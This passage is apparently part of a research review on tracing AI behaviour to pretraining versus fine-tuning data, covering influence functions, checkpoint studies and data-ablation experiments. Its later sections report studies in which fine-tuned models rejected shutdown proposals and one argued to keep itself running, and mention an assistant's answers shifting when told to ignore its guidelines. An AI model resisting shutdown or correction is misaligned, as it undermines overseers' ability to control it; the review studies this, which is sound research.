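Dividing the nats into shares for pretraining and fine-tuning would mean little. Suppose the refusal is 40 tokens long. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens would assign it about −433 nats. Measured from that baseline, pretraining contributed 373 nats and fine-tuning 40, or about 90% and 10%. But much of the pretraining gain would come from learning English spelling, grammar and common phrases, which a reply accepting the shutdown would depend on equally. In the example,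 fine-tuning determined which of the two replies the assistant preferred, despite its smaller share.

Ruis and colleagues come closer to answering the second question, because they take the query gradient from the fine-tuned model. In the example, their scores would estimate small changes around −20. But they ranked only pretraining documents, so any fine-tuning examples that helped add the 40 nats would be missing from the ranking.

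### Whether fine-tuning mainly enhances existing abilities

Ruis and colleagues leave out the fine-tuning stage because, they write, its purpose is to make models more aligned and better at following instructions. They cite three studies from 2024 as evidence that supervised fine-tuning mainly enhances abilities a model already has.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a common and influential hypothesis that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, while instruction tuning sets the style and format of its answers. The researchers who proposed it fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 selected examples, and human judges rated its answers close to those of GPT-4.

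Even if this view is correct, it does not justify both of the simplifications that Ruis and colleagues make. Leaving out the fine-tuning data is justified only if fine-tuning examples contributed little to the worked solutions they scored. A base model might already be able to calculate slopes but learn from fine-tuning examples to write out the formula, number the steps and state the result, and the scores cover all of that text. Ruis and colleagues suggest applying their method to the fine-tuning data in future work, which would directly test how much those examples contributed.

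Setting $M$ to the identity requires the more specific assumption that fine-tuning preserves the effects of different pretraining documents to about the same degree. Fine-tuning could "enhance" an ability by strengthening the effect of some documents and weakening that of others. An assistant's arithmetic ability could come entirely from pretraining and still depend on different documents from the ones that rank highest when $M$ is the identity.

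Fine-tuning can change a model's parameters only slightly and still remove a document's effect on them. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for two fine-tuned models, the distance from the base model's parameters was at most 8% of the size of those parameters. But $M$ depends on how the end point changes when the starting point changes, not on how far the parameters move. Suppose the fine-tuning data push one parameter to 1.00 wherever it starts. If it starts at 0.98, fine-tuning moves it by only about 2%. A document that had raised the starting value to 0.99 would make no difference to the assistant, so $M$ is zero in that direction.

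The assumption matters less for the strongest correlations between slope questions, which would probably remain strong under a better treatment of fine-tuning. Two slope questions with almost identical query gradients will have almost identical scores for any $M$, because both gradients pass through the same matrix. The average correlation of 0.32 could rise or fall, depending on whether fine-tuning preserves what the questions share. The order of the top documents could also change, as the two-parameter example shows.

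Researchers could test the assumption without repeating pretraining. They could briefly train one copy of the base model on a group of high-scoring documents and another copy on a matched group, fine-tune both in the same way, and compare the probabilities they give to the completion. If the difference matched the scores' prediction with $M$ as the identity, the assumption would be reasonable for those documents. Neither main study reports such a test.

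The defence also applies only to supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3 then went through preference training and reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own derivative, and $M$ for such a model is the product of these derivatives.

### Calculating the missing term

Approximate unrolling estimates $M$ from the fine-tuning run itself. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ (the size of the step) moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$. If the starting point shifts by $\delta$, the result shifts by about $(I - \eta H)\,\delta$, where $H$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Over $K$ steps with roughly constant curvature, the fraction of a shift that survives in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is

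$$(1 - \eta\sigma)^K \approx e^{-\eta K \sigma}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, $\eta K$ is 1. A direction with a curvature of 2.3 then keeps about a tenth of its shift, while one with a curvature of 0.01 keeps 99%. The identity assumption is therefore accurate only in directions where the fine-tuning loss curves little.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* turns this into a practical method called SOURCE. It divides training into segments, treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each, and estimates the curvature with EK-FAC. For a document from the first of two stages, SOURCE calculates the shift the document causes by the end of that stage, then scales it by the fraction that survives the second stage.

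Multi-stage influence functions reach a similar result in another way. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, point out that with a strongly convex fine-tuning loss, which has a single minimum, every starting point would lead to the same final model. No pretraining document would then have any influence. Real fine-tuning usually ends near where it began, so they model it as minimising the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty, $\alpha$ times the squared distance from the base parameters. The fraction of a shift that survives is then

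$$\frac{2\alpha}{\sigma + 2\alpha}.$$

This also preserves shifts in flat directions and removes them in steep ones. But $\alpha$ has no counterpart in ordinary fine-tuning, so researchers have to choose it, whereas SOURCE uses the actual learning rate and number of steps.

Chen and colleagues checked their scores by removing one pretraining image at a time, repeating pretraining and fine-tuning, and measuring the change in loss. For a small image classifier whose pretrained layers also changed during fine-tuning, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.40. Tripling the number of fine-tuning examples and steps reduced the average size of the scores from 0.22 to 0.15, as expected if longer fine-tuning removes more of the effect of pretraining.

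Bao and colleagues applied the multi-stage approach to language models, using one EK-FAC approximation for pretraining and another for fine-tuning. They asked a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters about facts and checked whether sentences stating those facts ranked highly. The multi-stage scores did better than scores computed entirely on the fine-tuned model, but only with small damping, and even the best results were far from perfect. Like other fact-tracing tests, this one measures only relevance. In a case study, a model with about 3 billion parameters wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China. The top-ranked article was about fortune cookies, but it said they are not a Chinese tradition and traced a similar cookie to Kyoto.

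No study appears to have used either method to trace pretraining documents through fine-tuning in models as large as those in the two main studies. The two-stage tests of SOURCE used only image classifiers, and the largest language model it was tested on had 120 million parameters and one training stage. Part of the difficulty is getting access to the saved copies of a model that unrolling needs. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), who released the first open-source version of SOURCE in *Bergson*, note that the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final parameters, so outside researchers can use SOURCE only on their own fine-tuning.

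Exact unrolling, which differentiates through every training step, is more accurate over short runs. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared each method's predicted changes with the actual changes in 400 retrained models. The average rank correlation was 0.98 for exact unrolling, 0.39 for SOURCE and 0.26 for EK-FAC. They also used exact unrolling on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA, but traced its behaviour only to fine-tuning data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports exact derivatives through training for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

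Exact unrolling could supply the missing term in either study. Working backwards through the fine-tuning run from a query gradient gives $M^\top \nabla_\theta f(\theta^a)$, a vector with no more entries than the original gradient. Researchers could then search the pretraining data as before, using this vector in place of the query gradient. This would add one backward pass through fine-tuning for each query.

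It is uncertain whether this would work over a realistic fine-tuning run. When Lee and colleagues differentiated through all 30,518 training steps of an 86-million-parameter model, 45% of the scores grew too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the size of the derivatives fixed the overflow, but the scores then predicted the results of retraining barely better than chance. Over 100 training steps of a 152-million-parameter model, the typical correlation between the scores and the retraining results was at least 0.86. Even within short windows, the rankings of individual pieces of text did not carry over to runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, although broader patterns did, such as which kinds of training text had the strongest effects.

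## Evidence from training stages on where reasoning and self-descriptions arise

Researchers can run the later training stages and measure the result instead of estimating how fine-tuning changes the effect of pretraining. Some experiments compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. These show when a behaviour appears, but not which text produced it. Other experiments change the data at one stage, keep the rest of training the same and test the finished model. These can show that a type of text matters, but usually only for thousands or millions of documents at once.

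### A stock denial in OLMo 2

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Kristina Šekrst of the University of Zagreb used checkpoints to find out when a model begins to describe itself as an AI. Šekrst mainly tested the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining and after each stage of fine-tuning. One test gave the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured the probability of the next word. Other tests asked the model about its consciousness in several ways.

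| Measure | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" | 0.1% | 25% | 23% | 21% |
| Probability of "access" | 96% | 24% | 21% | 25% |
| Replies that speak as an AI | 2% | 31% | 34% | 34% |
| Claims to be conscious when asked directly | 30% | 25% | 12% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of the word "feelings", given the rest of the phrase, from 0.0013 to 0.246, about a 190-fold increase, or 5.2 nats. The base model almost always predicted "access" instead, which fits ordinary English usage. In Dolma, a collection of text similar to the model's pretraining data, "I don't have access" is 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings".

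Šekrst had expected the denial to become more likely during pretraining, because Dolma contains conversations with chatbots, but the probability of "feelings" stayed low through four trillion tokens. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma and about 2,660 times per billion in the fine-tuning data. At those rates, the model would have seen it roughly 1,100 times in pretraining and 1,700 times in one pass through the 0.65 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, so the number of copies explains little of the difference between the two stages. The copies in fine-tuning were concentrated, came late, and mostly appeared in the assistant's replies.

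These results are compatible with the thematic influence that Grosse and colleagues found for the shutdown reply. The base model could already play an AI character, but it rarely did so without a story. Of the 765 passages in which it spoke as an AI, 74% came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. When a prompt asked the question without a story, it spoke as an AI less than 1% of the time. At the end of pretraining, it wrote about AI in the third person 17 times as often as it spoke as one. In the finished assistant, first-person passages were about twice as common as third-person ones.

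The transcripts that Grosse and colleagues scored resemble a story about a chatbot more than a question on its own. The texts with high influence scores could therefore be ones that taught the model how such a character talks, even if fine-tuning made that character the default speaker.

The default also depends on the conversation's format and wording. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the share of replies in which the finished assistant spoke as an AI fell from 34% to 5%. The assistant said no in 23 of 25 attempts when asked directly if it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts. These differences are another reason not to rely on a single reply, such as the refusal to be shut down.

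This model's checkpoints show that its self-descriptions changed during supervised fine-tuning and that its claims of consciousness dropped during preference training. The reinforcement learning stage changed little, but it rewarded answers that a program could check, so there was no obvious reason for it to affect self-descriptions. Larger assistants go through much more fine-tuning, and some developers deliberately train them to express uncertainty about consciousness.

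### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to the prospect of being shut down, even when the training text never mentions wanting to survive. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five versions of each of five open models, teaching each version a different meaning of "I": its weights (its parameters), the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what it was and when it would cease to exist. A second AI model checked that the dialogues expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

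The researchers then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these five things without affecting the model's performance. Compared with the original models, the versions that identified with the thing in question rejected the proposal more often:

| What the model learned to identify with | Increase in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Running process | 52 |
| Weights | 45 |
| Model family | 27 |
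| Preferences | 24 |
| Goal | 8 |

In 14 of the 20 comparisons involving something a version did not identify with, the version rejected the proposal less often than before, so the versions had not become more resistant to change in general. Versions that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but 18% if the replacement was unrelated.

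The fine-tuning text stated when the model would end but not that ending was bad, so the models must have learned to associate ending with something bad earlier. Pretraining is a plausible source, since the desert story that influenced the 2023 shutdown reply links death with the wish to avoid it, as do many other texts. But the association could also come from earlier fine-tuning, because the models Hao and Ho call base models include released assistants, such as Gemma-4-31B-it. They also trained each version only once and measured choices between fixed options, not attempts to prevent a shutdown.

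De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained self-preservation more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on answers that argued for keeping it running. One set of answers gave practical reasons, such as the loss of unfinished work, and another also gave the model a personal stake in continuing. They then tested the fine-tuned models in 36 simulated conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events.

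The answers with an explicit personal reason produced the strongest self-preservation. In one test, the model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user kept asking for a short incident note, but the model recommended keeping itself available and cited the context it had built up. A judge model scored the conversation 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model didn't refuse the task or deceive anyone.

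Both studies show that fine-tuning can produce self-preserving answers, but neither shows that released assistants acquired such answers this way. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy also found that further training on harmless data could erase a behaviour the model had learned in earlier fine-tuning, while leaving its abilities intact.

### Adding and removing text about AI

The most direct evidence that pretraining text affects an assistant's behaviour comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice and colleagues. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data by filtering out documents about AI in general and about hostile machines, including fictional ones such as HAL 9000. For other models, they kept the ordinary data and added AI-written documents in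 which an AI behaved well or badly in a high-stakes situation. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens when added throughout.

Every model then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Each test question described a situation involving a topic such as deception, power or shutdown, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The "after" figures come from tests in which the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

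| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before fine-tuning | Misaligned choices after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had the clearest effect, and it lasted through fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues based these documents on the test questions, which could have made the test too easy. But adding them throughout pretraining also reduced misaligned choices on questions with no matching documents, from 40% to 6% before fine-tuning and from 31% to 7% after.

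Removing text about AI comes closer to testing the shutdown rankings, because the filter targeted the kinds of stories and essays that ranked highly. Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 6 afterwards, which supports the view that such texts affect an assistant's behaviour. However, the filter was far broader than a list of influential documents, so the result does not confirm that the top-ranked ones mattered most.

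The 45% baseline is also hard to interpret. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. The base model trained on ordinary data had the strongest tendency to choose options by their position, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect trouble with the test rather than an expectation that AIs behave badly.

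Adding text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices by 6 points, but the assistant fine-tuned from it had a rate 13 points lower than the ordinary assistant's. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help fine-tuning suppress it. When they added such text only at the end of pretraining, the assistant made more misaligned choices than the ordinary one.

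If the reversal is real, influence scores that assume fine-tuning changes nothing could get the sign wrong. These documents would be scored as making misaligned choices more likely, when they made such choices less likely in the assistant. But each data mixture had only one training run, which took about 20,000 processor-hours. In the base model, the effect was small, and the added text had no effect on questions with no matching documents.

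Long stories featuring a virtuous AI, added late in pretraining, helped much less than short documents about AI in specific high-stakes situations. The researchers suggest that much of the text in stories is plot and setting, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not generalise from them to the tests. If so, essays about AI risk, like those that ranked highly for the assistant's stated goals, may affect its choices more than a scene about Hal does.

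### When pretraining and fine-tuning have to match

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found an effect of pretraining that appeared only with suitable fine-tuning. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents. Each comment judged the preceding text by a written set of values. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained with these comments throughout pretraining on 500 billion tokens, another only near the end, and a third without them. They then fine-tuned all three on the same 300,000 example conversations, written in the commentator's voice.

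The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The model that had seen the comments throughout training chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the one that had never seen them. Adding the comments only near the end brought no improvement. But late comments worked at least as well as early ones at helping models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

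In contrast, Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from late additions, possibly because their documents described situations much like those in the tests, while the comments expressed general values that the model had to apply to new cases. The advantage of early comments also grew with scale. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored only about 2 points higher with early comments than with no comments.

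The improvement on the dilemmas required both the early comments and fine-tuning on answers in the commentator's voice. When Minder and colleagues replaced those answers with ordinary ones to the same prompts, the early comments no longer gave a clear advantage.

Another experiment separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning more cleanly. The comments often cited numbered articles from the set of values. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles, then gave the assistant prompts that called for them. The model with early comments still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never did. The assistant could therefore have learned these citations only in pretraining.

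The experiments by Minder and colleagues do not establish their general conclusion that fine-tuning cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining. They tested one kind of persona with a modest amount of supervised fine-tuning, and the work on self-concept shows that fine-tuning can redirect a model's choices with very little data. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning creates new values or attaches existing ones to a new object.

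*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found that the effect of pretraining depends on later training. In an artificial world of simple tasks, researchers varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, trained the models to behave well, and then fine-tuned them to misbehave on one task. When that task was easy, the share made little difference to how far the misbehaviour spread. When it was hard, a larger share raised the ratio of the spread to the effect on the task itself from about 0.20 to 0.37.

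### Correcting mistakes before fine-tuning

Checkpoints show that some reasoning behaviour appears well before fine-tuning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested whether base models could notice and correct mistakes, an ability DeepSeek had attributed to reinforcement learning. The researchers used 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They gave each one questions about mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, along with reasoning that contained a planted error and led to a wrong answer. The prompt ended with "Wait,", which invited the model to reconsider.

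One 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, after only 198 billion tokens of pretraining, wrote "we forgot the cow!" and revised its answer. In 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set, the model recovered from at least one planted error. A single recovery was enough to count, even though one of the sets had more than 9,000 questions. Better evidence is that accuracy rose with pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 on a logarithmic scale.

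The models were less successful at fixing their own mistakes, doing so at least once in 154 of 240 combinations. These question sets were unusually difficult because they included only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered incorrectly. With more pretraining, the models got better at indicating that something was wrong, but improved less consistently at finding the right answer.

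The word "Wait," in the prompt accounted for part of the models' success at correcting planted errors. Without it, they still corrected more of these errors as pretraining went on, usually without mentioning them. They did much better when the prompt included "Wait, I made a mistake". A base model can therefore be able to correct a mistake without reliably doing so.

These results fit Ruis and colleagues' finding that models learn general methods from pretraining, and extend it to questions harder than calculating a slope. But testing a checkpoint cannot show which documents taught the model to check its work. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* leaves that question to future research, and an influence-function study of these corrections would be a natural next step.

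### Training on procedures without content

If models learn procedures from pretraining, giving them more procedural data should help. *Procedural Pretraining* tests a version of this idea by training models on text generated by simple algorithms before any ordinary text. The generated text includes balanced brackets, sorted lists and sequences with duplicates removed. It is much more abstract than the web pages that explain slopes, so the results bear only indirectly on Ruis and colleagues' conclusion.

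Tiny two-layer models recalled an item from a long list with about 10% accuracy, and training on balanced brackets raised this to 98%. Shuffling the procedural sequences, which kept the same symbols but destroyed their structure, removed the gains. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, had also found that procedural data prepared a small model for multiplication better than ordinary web text did.

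Training first on procedural tokens, equal to 0.1% to 0.3% of the main data, also improved models later trained on ordinary web text, code or mathematics. These models needed only 55% of the usual web text, or 86% of the usual mathematics, to reach the same loss. The gains appeared in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and persisted after fine-tuning on particular tasks.

Copying only the attention layers from the procedurally trained model helped most for pure code, while copying only the feed-forward layers helped most for ordinary language. Copying both worked best for documented code and mathematics written in words. Both main influence studies left out the attention layers, so they could have missed part of what models learn from procedural text.

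This experiment changes the training data and measures the result, which an influence ranking does not do. It shows that teaching a model procedures early can help it learn other things later.

### Influential examples in reasoning fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data also affect mathematical reasoning, and influence functions can help find the useful examples. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied them to worked solutions that stronger models wrote for fine-tuning. Difficult mathematics problems improved reasoning in both mathematics and code, while easy coding tasks helped code reasoning most. Solutions that explored different approaches helped with both.

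The researchers then used these findings to change the mix of difficult and easy problems. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The AIME gain is less precise than it sounds, because it amounts to about three of the year's 30 problems.

The researchers retrained the model on the new mixture, which is a stronger test of usefulness than a ranking alone, but the test covers only fine-tuning. The slope study could not have found the role of exploration because its questions all used one standard method.

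### What reinforcement learning adds

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* quotes DeepSeek as saying that reflection emerges "as a result of the model's interaction with the reinforcement learning environment". The checkpoint results rule out the strongest version of this claim, because OLMo 2 corrected errors before any reinforcement learning. But Essential AI's researchers had to supply a mistake and a cue to reconsider, so reinforcement learning could still teach a model to check its work unprompted and to keep going until the answer is right. The researchers say it is an open question how these early signs develop into independent reasoning.

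A higher score after reinforcement learning is compatible with both positions. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts, and needs roughly 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. If reinforcement learning raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 60% of the time. The base model could already do every step, so one could say that training brought out abilities it had from pretraining. But the trained model can also solve a problem that was previously out of reach in practice.

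Comparing the two models over many attempts is more informative than comparing one answer from each. If the base model eventually solves everything the trained model does, reinforcement learning has mainly made good solutions more frequent. If the trained model solves problems that the base model fails even after many attempts, it more likely learned something new, although the new ability could still combine steps learned in pretraining.

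Some evidence suggests that earlier training stages matter more for an assistant's character. De la Fuente and Conmy cite a 2026 study by Engels and colleagues in which many safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later reinforcement learning. This finding may not hold for every developer or every kind of reward. Minder and colleagues note that some companies now use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that reinforcement learning can weaken a model's alignment. Neither Minder and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues trained their models with reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the effects of their pretraining data would persist after it.
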